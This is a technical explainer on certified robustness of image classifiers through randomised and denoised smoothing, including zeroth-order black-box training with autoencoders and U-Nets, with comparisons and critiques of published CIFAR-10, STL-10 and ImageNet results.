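The defender must first add noise to copies of the incoming image, which may already contain an adversarial perturbation, then denoise and classify each copy and count the votes. Salman and his co-authors train a separate denoiser for each value of $\sigma$.

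The proof needs no changes, because the theorem covers any function from images to labels, and the denoiser and classifier together form one. A poor denoiser lowers the vote shares, which leads to small radii or abstentions, but it cannot make a certificate false.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the whole smoothed system, which consists of the noise, the denoiser, the classifier and the vote. The classifier on its own is as fragile as before, so images sent straight to it get no protection. The certificate also assumes that the classifier stays the same, so if a provider replaces the model behind its service, the defender has to sample the votes again.

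A certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier's label is constant within the radius, but that label may be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only correctly classified images. Researchers normally compute the radius around a clean test image. After deployment, the defender can also compute it around an image that someone may have tampered with. If the tampering was smaller than the radius, the smoothed classifier would have given the original image the same label.

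The guarantee is probabilistic because the vote shares come from a sample. With $\alpha = 0.001$, each certification has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. In a test on 10,000 images, the expected number of such errors is at most ten.

The smoothed classifier $g$ also differs from a system that estimates its answer from a limited number of copies. Within the certified radius, an attacker cannot change the answer of $g$, but may be able to make the vote almost tied. Cohen and his co-authors note that the prediction procedure would then abstain frequently. Such an attack doesn't produce a wrong label, but it could make a service unusable for the images the attacker chooses.

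The radius is an $\ell_2$ distance. Gaussian noise suits this norm because it spreads equally in every direction. Salman and his co-authors explain that the method can be adapted to other norms for which randomised smoothing works, for example by using Laplace noise for the $\ell_1$ norm. The denoiser would then have to learn to remove that kind of noise.

### Two ways to train the denoiser

The usual way to train a denoiser is to minimise the mean squared error between its output and the clean image:

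$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|D_\theta(x+\delta)-x\big\|_2^2 .$$

Training requires only a collection of clean images. The defender adds the noise, so they know the correct output. The classifier does not appear in the loss, so training needs no gradient through it.

Mean squared error, however, treats all pixels alike, and a classifier may depend on fine details that contribute little to the total error. If a noisy patch could equally well have been fur or grass, the output with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two, which the classifier may recognise as neither. Consistent with this, Salman and his co-authors found that mean squared error was not the best objective for their purpose.

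The stability loss instead measures whether the classifier still gives the same answer:

$$L_{\mathrm{Stab}} = \mathbb{E}\;\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(F(D_\theta(x+\delta)),\, f(x)\big).$$

$F$ returns the classifier's scores for all classes, $f(x)$ is the label the classifier gives the clean image, and $\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy between them. The classifier supplies the label, so the defender needs no human labelling, but the denoiser also learns to preserve the classifier's mistakes.

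Unlike the mean squared error, this loss depends on the classifier, so reducing it requires the gradient of $F$ with respect to its input. A defender with full access can compute this gradient by backpropagation. For defenders with only query access, Salman and his co-authors used surrogate models instead.

The two losses also work together. Salman and his co-authors first trained some denoisers on mean squared error and then fine-tuned them on the stability loss. Zhang and colleagues write the objective as a weighted sum,

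$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}} + \gamma\, L_{\mathrm{Stab}},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the stability loss. In a black-box setting, only the gradient of the $\gamma$ term has to be estimated from queries.

### Results with full access to the classifier

Salman et al. tested denoised smoothing on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10. The table compares the certified accuracies (in per cent) of these denoised classifiers with those of the same kinds of classifier without a denoiser, and with those of classifiers trained on noisy images using Cohen et al.'s method.

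| Dataset and method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no denoiser | 32 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| ImageNet, denoiser with full access | 50 | 33 | 20 | 14 |
| ImageNet, classifier trained on noise | 62 | 52 | 45 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, no denoiser | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, denoiser with full access | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10, classifier trained on noise | 59 | 45 | 31 | 21 |

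On CIFAR-10, the denoiser came within four percentage points of retraining the classifier at all these radii. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%, but retraining achieved 52%, and the gap widened to 25 points at radius 1.0. Gaining certified accuracy also lowered standard accuracy. The ImageNet system that certified 33% at radius 0.5 classified 60% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 70% for the retrained classifier.

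These gains come from the denoiser and its training together, so they do not show how much the stability loss contributes. Salman and his co-authors compare the two losses in graphs and words but give no numerical gain. The evidence is also less complete for ImageNet, where they used the stability loss only to fine-tune denoisers already trained on mean squared error, because training from scratch would have taken too much computation.

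A sufficiently good denoiser can work very well without the stability loss. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a ready-made diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise, and reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5. Part of the improvement over the earlier 33% must come from their classifier, which was much larger and reached 88.6% accuracy on clean images, so their result doesn't show how much the stability loss helps a small denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier.

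Zhang and colleagues trained their own version of denoised smoothing on CIFAR-10 with full access to a ResNet-110. Its standard accuracy was 71.80%, and its certified accuracy was 51.74% at radius 0.25, 30.22% at 0.5 and 11.87% at 0.75. Salman and colleagues had reported a similar certified accuracy at radius 0.25, 56%, for a system with a standard accuracy of 72%. The difference is larger at radius 0.5, where they reported 41%, but for a system whose standard accuracy was only 62% because it gave up more accuracy on unperturbed images in exchange for robustness at larger radii.

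## How is a defence trained through a black box, and how well did it work?

Zhang and colleagues trained a denoiser with true gradients, which gave a ResNet-110 a certified accuracy of 30.22% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. When they estimated the gradients from queries instead and kept the rest of the design the same, certified accuracy fell to 5.06%. Adding an autoencoder raised it to 35.50%, higher than with true gradients and no autoencoder. The autoencoder makes the gradient much easier to estimate, but it would also have helped a defender with true gradients.

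### The direct approach

Zeroth-order denoised smoothing (ZO-DS) uses the same denoiser and loss as ordinary denoised smoothing. The denoiser is a DnCNN, a standard convolutional network for removing noise from images. The only change is that ZO-DS estimates the gradient of the stability loss with an RGE at the denoised image.

The weak point is the gradient estimate. Its error is typically four times as long as the gradient itself, even with 192 directions. Averaging over a batch of training images cancels some of this error, but the updates were still so noisy that Zhang and colleagues cut the initial learning rate from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$ to stabilise training.

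Extra queries helped little beyond 100 directions. Standard accuracy rose from 19.50% with 20 directions to 41.38% with 100, but only to 44.81% with 192. Going from 100 to 192 nearly doubled the queries but raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 only from 4.78% to 5.06%.

CGE would remove the random error, but Zhang and colleagues considered its 3,072 queries per image impractical and did not run it. Their experiment therefore shows that the direct approach fails with up to 192 directions per image, but not how well it would work with all 3,072.

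### Estimating the gradient of a short code

Their remedy, ZO-AE-DS, puts an autoencoder between the denoiser and the classifier. An encoder compresses the denoised image into a code $z$ of 192 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds an image from the code. The classifier sees only the rebuilt image:

$$\mathcal{R}(f(x)) = f\big(\mathrm{Dec}(z)\big), \qquad z = \mathrm{Enc}\big(D_\theta(x)\big).$$

The defender owns both halves of the autoencoder but treats the decoder as part of the black box. The defender then estimates the gradient of $f'(z) = f(\mathrm{Dec}(z))$, which takes 192 numbers as input instead of 3,072. The denoiser and encoder come before the code $z$, so backpropagation handles them as it handled the denoiser alone.

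Shrinking the input sixteenfold also shrinks the variance of RGE sixteenfold, relative to the true gradient. With 192 directions, the typical error is now about as long as the gradient instead of four times as long, and the estimate points about 45 degrees away from the true gradient instead of 76. CGE also becomes practical, because it needs only 192 shifted codes to cover every coordinate.

The defender never has to work out how the decoder affects the gradient, because the measured change in loss already includes that effect. For example, take the loss $\ell(w) = w_1^2 + 3w_2$ again, and suppose the decoder turns a single number $z$ into the two-pixel image $(z, 2z)$. At $z = 1$ the image is $(1, 2)$ and the loss is 7. Raising $z$ by 0.01 gives the image $(1.01, 2.02)$ and a loss of 7.0801, so the estimated slope is 8.01, close to the exact slope of 8. This estimate needed one shifted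 query, whereas CGE on the image would have needed two.

A complete CGE on the code estimates every part of the gradient that training needs, because the denoiser and encoder can influence the classifier only through the code. However, the autoencoder limits which images the classifier can receive. In the example, these images all lie on the line $(z, 2z)$. In the real system, they contain only the detail that the decoder can rebuild from 192 numbers, both during training and afterwards.

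The autoencoder has to stay in place after training. Every noisy copy of an incoming image passes through the denoiser, the encoder and the decoder before the classifier labels it. The smoothing guarantee still holds, as it did with the denoiser alone.

### Two stages of training

Zhang and colleagues first train the autoencoder by itself on clean images to minimise the squared difference between each image and its reconstruction. This stage uses true gradients and doesn't query the black-box model.

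They then freeze the decoder and train the denoiser and the encoder together through the black box. In the version with CGE, the stability loss for one training image is handled as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, denoise it and encode the result as $z$.
2. Make 192 copies of $z$, raising a different number by $\mu = 0.005$ in each. Decode $z$ and all the copies, and query the classifier with the 193 resulting images.
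3. Compute the cross-entropy between each prediction and the classifier's answer on the clean image. The differences, divided by $\mu$, form the gradient estimate $a$.
4. Hold $a$ constant and backpropagate the single number $a^\top z$ through the encoder and the denoiser.

The decoder has to be frozen because training it on the stability loss would require the gradient at its output, an image of 3,072 numbers. That would bring back the original problem of estimating a gradient in so many dimensions. Freezing the decoder loses little accuracy. In a test with true gradients, training it as well raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 only from 38.50% to 38.88% and slightly lowered standard accuracy.

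The published description is unclear about how the second stage computes the mean squared error. This stage minimises the full denoised-smoothing loss with the encoder's output in place of the denoised image. Taken literally, that would mean comparing a code of 192 numbers with an image of 3,072. Someone reimplementing the method could decode the output first and compare the two images, which would need no queries because the defender knows the decoder's weights.

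In the best-performing version, the denoiser started from random weights and trained for 600 epochs (passes through the training set). Each epoch took about 29 minutes, compared with about one minute for ordinary denoised smoothing with true gradients.

### Which noise level did they use?

The paper gives the variance of the smoothing noise as $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, or $\sigma = 0.5$, but the results fit $\sigma = 0.25$ much better. The ResNet-110 that Zhang and colleagues trained on noisy images had a standard accuracy of 76.44% and a certified accuracy of 21.11% at radius 0.75. In the original experiments on randomised smoothing, the same type of classifier scored 77% and 25% with $\sigma = 0.25$, but 66% and 32% with $\sigma = 0.5$.

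The later paper *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2023) also gives a variance of 0.25 for its main experiments, which would mean $\sigma = 0.5$. But it reports separate results for $\sigma = 0.5$, where the standard accuracy of ZO-AE-DS is 63.24% instead of 70.90%, so the main experiments must have used a different noise level. Most likely, both papers give the standard deviation as if it were the variance.

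The difference matters for reproducing the results and explains why certified accuracy falls so steeply with the radius. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a label needs about 84% of the votes for a radius of 0.25, 97.7% for 0.5 and 99.87% for 0.75. If the classifier mislabels just 3% of the noisy copies after denoising, the input can't be certified at 0.5, even though the smoothed classifier is still right. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a radius of 0.75 would take only 93% of the votes.

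### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives standard accuracy and certified accuracy in per cent. Both zeroth-order systems used $q = 192$.

| Method | Standard accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-DS, with RGE | 44.81 | 19.16 | 5.06 | 0.30 |
| ZO-AE-DS, with CGE | 72.23 | 54.87 | 35.50 | 16.37 |
| Denoiser trained with true gradients | 71.80 | 51.74 | 30.22 | 11.87 |
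| Denoiser and autoencoder trained with true gradients | 75.97 | 59.12 | 38.50 | 18.18 |
| Classifier trained on noise | 76.44 | 60.64 | 41.19 | 21.11 |

ZO-AE-DS is far more accurate than ZO-DS at every radius. It also beats the denoiser trained with true gradients, by 0.4 percentage points in standard accuracy and by 5.3 points in certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The autoencoder, which only ZO-AE-DS has, is probably the reason, since estimated gradients should not work better than true ones. Adding an autoencoder to the system trained with true gradients also raised its certified accuracy at radius 0.5, from 30.22% to 38.50%.

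The gap between the two systems with autoencoders is therefore the accuracy lost by having only query access. It is 3.7 points in standard accuracy, 4.3 at radius 0.25, 3.0 at 0.5 and 1.8 at 0.75. Retraining the classifier on noisy images does better still, beating ZO-AE-DS by 4 to 6 points, but a defender with only query access can't do it.

The gap was even smaller on VGG-16, another image classifier. ZO-AE-DS reached a certified accuracy of 34.39% at radius 0.5, against 34.60% for the same system trained with true gradients. A wider denoiser raised the true-gradient system to 37.59% at this radius, while ZO-AE-DS fell slightly to 34.20%. In standard accuracy and at the other two radii, the wider denoiser helped both systems, but the one trained with true gradients gained more.

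Verma and colleagues report similar results in their comparison of the two zeroth-order methods on the ResNet-110. ZO-AE-DS had a standard accuracy of 70.90% and certified accuracies of 53.45%, 33.21% and 12.45% at the three radii. ZO-DS had a standard accuracy of 42.34% and certified accuracies of 18.12%, 5.01% and 0.19%.

The two papers report different results for training with true gradients. According to Verma and colleagues, the first-order system with an autoencoder reached a certified accuracy of 46.45% at radius 0.5 and 32.19% at 0.75, which would mean that having only queries lowers certified accuracy by about 13 and 20 points. These figures are hard to accept because the same table gives 25.67% at radius 0.75 for a classifier retrained on noise, and it would be surprising if leaving the classifier unchanged, as the first-order system does, worked better than retraining it. The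 smaller gap in the other paper seems more believable, though only one group's experiments support it.

### Why does the autoencoder help?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder acts as an extra smoothing operation. This makes sense because noise spreads over all 3,072 values of an image, so most of the noise that remains after denoising is lost when the autoencoder compresses the image to 192 numbers. The image's main content is preserved better because the autoencoder was trained to keep it.

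In ablations that again used true gradients, inserting the pre-trained autoencoder and training only the denoiser raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 30.22% to 35.68%. Training the encoder along with the denoiser added another 2.8 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from inserting an autoencoder that had been trained without noisy images or the classifier's predictions.

The autoencoder's added parameters alone do not seem to account for the gain, although the authors observe that it can be regarded as the second half of a larger denoiser. The VGG-16 results provide some evidence. With true gradients and no autoencoder, widening the denoiser raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 only from 30.21% to 31.52%, and standard accuracy fell by almost 5 points. Keeping the narrower denoiser and adding the autoencoder raised certified accuracy to 34.60%, and standard accuracy also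 rose. However, widening is only one of many ways to make a denoiser larger.

### How much does the quality of the estimate matter?

Zhang and colleagues also trained both systems with fewer directions. In the table below, $d/q$ is roughly RGE's squared error divided by the squared length of the gradient. The entry for CGE is zero.

| Method | $q$ | $d/q$ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.5 |
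|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-DS, RGE | 20 | 154 | 19.50 | 0.60 |
| ZO-DS, RGE | 100 | 31 | 41.38 | 4.78 |
| ZO-DS, RGE | 192 | 16 | 44.81 | 5.06 |
| ZO-AE-DS, RGE | 20 | 9.6 | 42.72 | 17.85 |
| ZO-AE-DS, RGE | 100 | 1.9 | 58.61 | 24.28 |
| ZO-AE-DS, RGE | 192 | 1.0 | 63.13 | 27.84 |
| ZO-AE-DS, CGE | 192 | 0 | 72.23 | 35.50 |

Certified accuracy rises steadily as the random error in the gradient estimates shrinks. With 20 directions, ZO-AE-DS certified more than three times as many images at radius 0.5 as ZO-DS did with 192, although its standard accuracy was about 2 points lower. Reduced random error cannot explain the whole gain, because the autoencoder also raised certified accuracy at this radius by 8 points when the gradients were exact.

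The last two rows are the cleanest comparison of the two estimators because they use the same architecture and number of queries. Switching from random directions to coordinates raised standard accuracy by 9.1 points and accuracy at radius 0.5 by 7.7 points.

Halving the code to 96 numbers would halve the queries CGE needs. With true gradients, the shorter code slightly lowered both standard accuracy, from 75.97% to 75.57%, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5, from 38.50% to 37.09%. Zhang and colleagues did not report the same test with estimated gradients, but a code with fewer coordinates shouldn't make the estimates any worse.

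The choice of denoiser may matter as much as the number of dimensions. Verma and colleagues replaced the DnCNN with a U-Net, a network whose skip connections carry fine detail past its compressed middle layers. They also added two terms to the loss that bring the classifier's outputs on clean and denoised images closer together. Their system used no autoencoder and took 192 random directions in the full 3,072 dimensions. It had a standard accuracy of 77.89% and a certified accuracy of 38.31% at radius 0.5.

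If that result is right, a large number of dimensions does not by itself make the direct approach fail, and ZO-DS failed partly because of its denoiser or its loss. Some of their other figures are a reason for caution, however. At radius 0.75, their system certified 27.82% with 100 directions but only 21.93% with 192, and it is not clear why better gradient estimates would have made it worse.

### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

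Zhang and colleagues found that starting the denoiser from random weights worked much better than training it on mean squared error first and using the black box only for fine-tuning. The second approach saves queries, because training on mean squared error needs none.

| Training of the denoiser in ZO-AE-DS | Standard accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 72.23 | 54.87 | 35.50 | 16.37 |
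| Pre-training, then fine-tuning | 59.74 | 42.61 | 26.26 | 11.13 |

They suggest that pre-training leaves the denoiser near a poor local optimum that further training cannot easily escape. Verma and colleagues found a similar difference with their U-Net and an autoencoder, and give the same explanation. Training from scratch gave 79.87% standard accuracy, while fine-tuning gave 67.52%. The fine-tuned version did very well early in training and then stopped improving.

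The low learning rate used for fine-tuning is another possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch for 600 epochs with an initial learning rate of $10^{-3}$. They fine-tuned for 200 epochs, starting at $10^{-5}$ and dividing the rate by ten every 40 epochs, so it ended at $10^{-9}$. With steps this small, the denoiser would stay close to its pre-trained weights whether or not there was a local optimum nearby. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate would help to distinguish the two explanations, but neither paper reports such a test.

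The finding hasn't settled the matter for later work, since *DeepZero* went back to pre-training followed by fine-tuning and dropped the autoencoder altogether.

### Results on STL-10

STL-10 is a set of colour photographs with ten classes and relatively few labelled training images. Each photograph is $96 \times 96$ pixels, or 27,648 numbers, nine times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Zhang and colleagues compressed each photograph to a code of 576 numbers and defended a ResNet-18 that classified 76.6% of unperturbed test images correctly. Both zeroth-order methods used 576 directions.

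| Method | Standard accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-DS, with RGE | 38.60 | 21.50 | 9.58 | 3.29 |
| ZO-AE-DS, with CGE | 45.67 | 35.78 | 26.70 | 17.91 |
| Denoiser trained with true gradients | 53.36 | 35.83 | 21.61 | 9.86 |
| Denoiser and autoencoder trained with true gradients | 54.26 | 43.99 | 34.85 | 25.56 |

ZO-AE-DS again did better than ZO-DS, by 7 points in standard accuracy and by 14 to 17 points at the three radii. It also certified more images at radii 0.5 and 0.75 than the first-order denoiser without an autoencoder. But it was about 8 points worse at every radius than the first-order system with an autoencoder, a gap roughly twice the largest one on CIFAR-10.

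The authors suggest that its standard accuracy is lower because the code may be too short for such large images, and because errors in the gradient estimates may do more harm when there are few training images. Verma and colleagues also blame the autoencoder's bottleneck, which they say removes fine detail.

The bottleneck probably does not explain the gap on STL-10. With true gradients, the system with the autoencoder had a slightly higher standard accuracy than the one without, 54.26% against 53.36%, so the compression did no visible harm. Compression did do harm on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the ratio was 130 to one. Random variance cannot explain the gap on STL-10 either, because CGE has none. Its step size of 0.005 still causes some bias, which may interact badly with noise in training, but the experiments do not isolate the cause.

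On unperturbed photographs, the undefended ResNet-18 scored 76.6% and ZO-AE-DS scored 45.67%, a drop of 31 points. About 22 of those points would have been lost even with true gradients instead of estimated ones, because the classifier receives noisy images that a denoiser and an autoencoder have only partly restored.

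## Does it work on larger images and other kinds of model?

The autoencoder made zeroth-order training practical on CIFAR-10 and also improved the defence. But it seriously harmed performance on photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, where a later system without an autoencoder came much closer to the accuracy achieved with true gradients. Language models present a different problem, because text can't be changed by the small amounts needed to estimate a gradient.

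### Photographs from ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues tested ZO-AE-DS on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 38,472 training images and 1,500 test images. They lacked the computing resources for the full dataset. The encoder compresses each image from 150,528 numbers to 1,152. The table gives standard and certified accuracy in per cent, and includes the later system from *DeepZero*.

| Method | Standard accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
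|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser trained with true gradients | 89.33 | 81.67 | 68.87 | 49.80 |
| Denoiser and autoencoder trained with true gradients | 71.07 | 63.40 | 53.60 | 42.87 |
| ZO-AE-DS, with CGE | 63.60 | 52.80 | 43.13 | 32.73 |
| *DeepZero*, no autoencoder | 86.02 | 76.61 | 61.80 | 43.05 |

ZO-AE-DS's standard accuracy is about 26 points below that of the denoiser trained with true gradients. Inserting the autoencoder accounts for 18 of those points, and estimating the gradients for the other 7 or so. At radius 0.75, the autoencoder accounts for a drop of only 7 points and the estimated gradients for 10.

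The next table shows the same two effects separately for all three datasets, in percentage points. The autoencoder's effect is the change it makes when the gradients are exact. The effect of estimation is the further change when the gradients are estimated from queries instead.

| Dataset | Compression | Autoencoder, standard accuracy | Autoencoder, radius 0.5 | Estimation, standard accuracy | Estimation, radius 0.5 |
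|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 to 1 | +4.2 | +8.3 | −3.7 | −3.0 |
| STL-10 | 48 to 1 | +0.9 | +13.2 | −8.6 | −8.2 |
| ImageNet subset | 130 to 1 | −18.3 | −15.3 | −7.5 | −10.5 |

The datasets differ in more than their compression ratios, so the table cannot show at what ratio an autoencoder starts to do harm. But 130 to one is clearly too much for these photographs. A longer code would keep more detail, but CGE would need more queries, one for each number in the code. At the 16-to-one ratio used for CIFAR-10, the code would have 9,408 numbers and each gradient would take about eight times as many queries.

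Zhang and colleagues also report a run with 1,152 random directions, which reached a standard accuracy of only 26.93% and certified 11.67% of images at radius 0.5. Their table labels this run ZO-AE-DS, but their text describes it as ZO-DS, the version without an autoencoder. The text is probably right. Switching ZO-AE-DS from coordinates to the same number of random directions lowered standard accuracy by 9 points on CIFAR-10, and if the table were right, it would have lowered it by 37 points here. Without an autoencoder, the ratio $d/q$ would be 131, and ZO-DS did about as badly on CIFAR-10 at a similar ratio.

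### Fine-tuning the last layer of the denoiser

*DeepZero*, which has three authors in common with the earlier work, sends the denoised image directly to the classifier, a ResNet-50. It estimates the gradient with respect to a small set of the denoiser's weights instead of the image, to keep the number of dimensions manageable.

The denoiser was again a DnCNN. The researchers first trained it for 90 epochs to minimise mean squared error, without querying the classifier. A pruning method then scored each weight by how much removing it would disturb training, and kept the top 5%. Nearly all of these weights were in the first and last layers, so the researchers fine-tuned only the last layer.

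Fine-tuning minimises the stability loss. The defender raises one weight slightly, denoises the image again, queries the classifier and records the change in the loss. Repeating this for each weight gives an estimate of the gradient with respect to the weights, without using the chain rule to get from the image to the weights. A whole denoiser has too many weights for this to be practical, but the last layer of a standard colour DnCNN has only 1,728. Changing these weights doesn't affect the output of the earlier layers, so the defender can compute that output once and reuse it.

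With the same 1,152 queries per gradient estimate as ZO-AE-DS, this system gained 22 points of standard accuracy and 19 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.5. It scored 3 to 7 points below the denoiser trained with true gradients. It also beat the system that combined true gradients with an autoencoder, clearly at the smaller radii but by a negligible 0.18 points at radius 0.75. Better gradient estimates alone therefore could not have raised ZO-AE-DS to this level.

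The comparison leaves out the pre-trained denoiser before fine-tuning. That denoiser might already have scored close to 86%, in which case the zeroth-order stage added almost nothing, or it might have scored much lower. The published results therefore do not show how much of the accuracy came from queries.

The zeroth-order stage may have done little, because it changed only one layer for 20 epochs, with a learning rate that started at $10^{-5}$ and fell tenfold every four epochs. If the gradients stayed about the same size, 90% of the weights' total movement happened in the first four epochs. But mean squared error is an imperfect objective for denoised smoothing, so even a small correction towards the stability loss may have helped. To find out how robust the model is without this stage, a defender can certify it with the pre-trained denoiser before sending any training queries.

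### A U-Net and a richer loss

Verma and colleagues blamed the denoiser for the poor results on large images, arguing that a DnCNN loses fine detail that the classifier needs. They replaced it with RDUNet, a U-Net with five encoder blocks and four decoder blocks, whose skip connections preserve that detail. RDUNet computes a correction and adds it to the noisy image.

They call the system ZO-RUDS when the U-Net feeds the classifier directly, and ZO-AE-RUDS when an autoencoder sits between the two. Both minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

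$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{CS}} L_{\mathrm{CS}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{MMD}} L_{\mathrm{MMD}}, \qquad \lambda_{\mathrm{CS}}=1,\quad \lambda_{\mathrm{MMD}}=4.$$

The cross-entropy $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the stability loss of the earlier systems. The cosine term $L_{\mathrm{CS}}$ compares the directions of the full score vectors for the clean and denoised images, so it also reflects changes in the scores of classes other than the top-scoring one. As printed, the term is the cosine similarity itself, so minimising it would make the two vectors less similar. The code presumably uses the opposite sign.

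The last term, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares groups of images instead of pairs. It maps the classifier's outputs into a space of features and measures the squared distance between the average for clean images and the average for denoised ones. Verma and colleagues state that they use only the classifier's predicted labels and probabilities, although their notation suggests features from inside the classifier, which a query-only defender could not see. None of the three terms compares pixels, so all of the training signal has to come through the black box.

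The next table shows their results with 192 directions for CIFAR-10 and 576 for STL-10. The figures for ZO-AE-DS come from their own rerun.

| Dataset and method | Standard accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ZO-AE-DS | 70.90 | 53.45 | 33.21 | 12.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ZO-RUDS | 77.89 | 58.92 | 38.31 | 21.93 |
| CIFAR-10, ZO-AE-RUDS | 79.87 | 61.32 | 42.90 | 23.21 |
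| STL-10, ZO-AE-DS | 44.78 | 33.41 | 26.10 | 16.43 |
| STL-10, ZO-RUDS | 58.20 | 47.83 | 40.32 | 29.89 |
| STL-10, ZO-AE-RUDS | 68.29 | 57.93 | 47.31 | 33.22 |

The 35-point margin on CIFAR-10 reported in the abstract is ZO-RUDS's lead over ZO-DS, a method that had already failed. ZO-RUDS leads ZO-AE-DS, the best earlier zeroth-order defence, by 7 points, and ZO-AE-RUDS leads it by 9. On STL-10, the gains are larger, at 13 and 24 points.

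Verma and colleagues credit the U-Net for most of this, but their ablation suggests that the loss mattered more, at least in the version with an autoencoder. Trained on cross-entropy alone, ZO-AE-RUDS certified 54.90%, 36.01% and 17.03% of CIFAR-10 images at the three radii, close to the 54.87%, 35.50% and 16.37% that Zhang and colleagues had reported with a DnCNN. Adding the cosine term brought standard accuracy to 73.21%, and adding the discrepancy term brought it to 79.87%. The obvious test would be to train a DnCNN on the same three losses, but nobody has reported doing so.

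Their other argument for the U-Net is that its gradient estimates have about a third of the variance of a DnCNN's. This is weak evidence because they measured absolute variance, which also falls when the gradients are shorter.

The type of classifier seems to make little difference. On CIFAR-10, ZO-AE-RUDS had a standard accuracy of 79.87% with a ResNet-110, 79.83% with VGG-16 and 79.89% with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. These accuracies are closer than one would expect from such different networks.

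### Are the U-Net results consistent?

The paper describes the gradient estimate in two incompatible ways. Its equation for ZO-RUDS shifts the denoiser's parameters, while its algorithm shifts the denoised image. The experiments probably used the algorithm's version, because 192 random directions would be almost useless for a U-Net's millions of parameters, and a neighbouring equation applies the chain rule at the denoised image.

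The algorithm draws directions from a normal distribution, whereas the equation takes them from the unit sphere and multiplies by $d$. With standard normal directions, that factor would make the estimates 3,072 times too large. An optimiser that rescales its steps, such as Adam, would correct for this, but plain gradient descent would not. The algorithm for ZO-AE-RUDS also shifts the image, although the autoencoder is meant to let the defender shift a short code instead.

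A more serious reason for doubt is that accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 is lower with 192 directions than with 20 or 100, with or without the autoencoder.

| Directions | ZO-RUDS, standard | ZO-RUDS, radius 0.75 | ZO-AE-RUDS, standard | ZO-AE-RUDS, radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62.10 | 24.56 | 63.59 | 30.23 |
| 100 | 74.60 | 27.82 | 76.34 | 30.22 |
| 192 | 77.89 | 21.93 | 79.87 | 23.21 |

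As the number of directions increases, standard accuracy rises, as expected, but certified accuracy at radius 0.75 falls. A higher level of smoothing noise in the runs with fewer directions probably doesn't explain the fall. More noise usually lowers standard accuracy and helps at large radii, but in the paper's comparison of noise levels, raising $\sigma$ to 0.5 lowered the certified accuracy of ZO-RUDS at this radius to 12.48%.

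The results on STL-10 are also hard to reconcile with the theory of gradient estimation. ZO-RUDS uses 576 random directions in 27,648 dimensions, so the typical error of its gradient estimate should be about seven times the length of the gradient, but it still reached 58.20% standard accuracy. Adding an autoencoder while keeping random directions should have cut the error to about the length of the gradient, yet accuracy fell to 52.47%. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder's code being too short for such large images, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the same design with CGE reached 68.29%.

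The case for training directly on pixels rests on one paper whose details are inconsistent. The inconsistencies don't prove the main results wrong, but an independent replication would be more useful than another variant. For large photographs, *DeepZero* offers a simpler method and more consistent numbers, though queries may have contributed little to them.

### Networks that reconstruct images

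The image-reconstruction network that Zhang and colleagues defended recovers handwritten digits, which is a small-scale version of a medical scanner's task. If $x$ is the original image, the measurement is $y = Ax$, where the matrix $A$ keeps only part of the information. The network estimates $x$ from $A^\top y$. A small perturbation can make it produce a badly distorted digit.

They attacked the systems with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly moves the input in the most damaging direction and pulls it back within the allowed perturbation size. The table gives the root mean square error of the reconstruction (lower is better) for perturbations of different $\ell_2$ lengths.

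| Method | No attack | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.112 | 0.346 | 0.493 | 0.596 |
| ZO-DS, with RGE | 0.197 | 0.217 | 0.262 | 0.356 |
| ZO-AE-DS, with CGE | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.217 | 0.330 |
| Denoiser and autoencoder trained with true gradients | 0.139 | 0.162 | 0.215 | 0.329 |

ZO-AE-DS performs almost the same as the version with true gradients. For perturbations of length 1, it cuts the error of the undefended network by more than half, but it slightly raises the error on unperturbed inputs. Even ZO-DS works tolerably here, probably because a digit has only 784 pixels, so 192 random directions cover a much larger share of the space than they do on CIFAR-10.

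Verma and colleagues repeated the experiment and reported an error of 0.139 at length 1 for ZO-AE-RUDS, with almost no loss on unperturbed inputs. All these figures are for one attack. Neither group gives a certified bound on the reconstruction error.

### What changes when the input is text

A finite difference needs a small change to the input and a numerical score for the output, and a chatbot provides neither. Replacing even one word is a large change, since no word lies 0.005 of the way from "open" to "closed". The output is open-ended text instead of a list of class scores, so defenders usually ask a second language model to score how harmful it is, and that score can be wrong.

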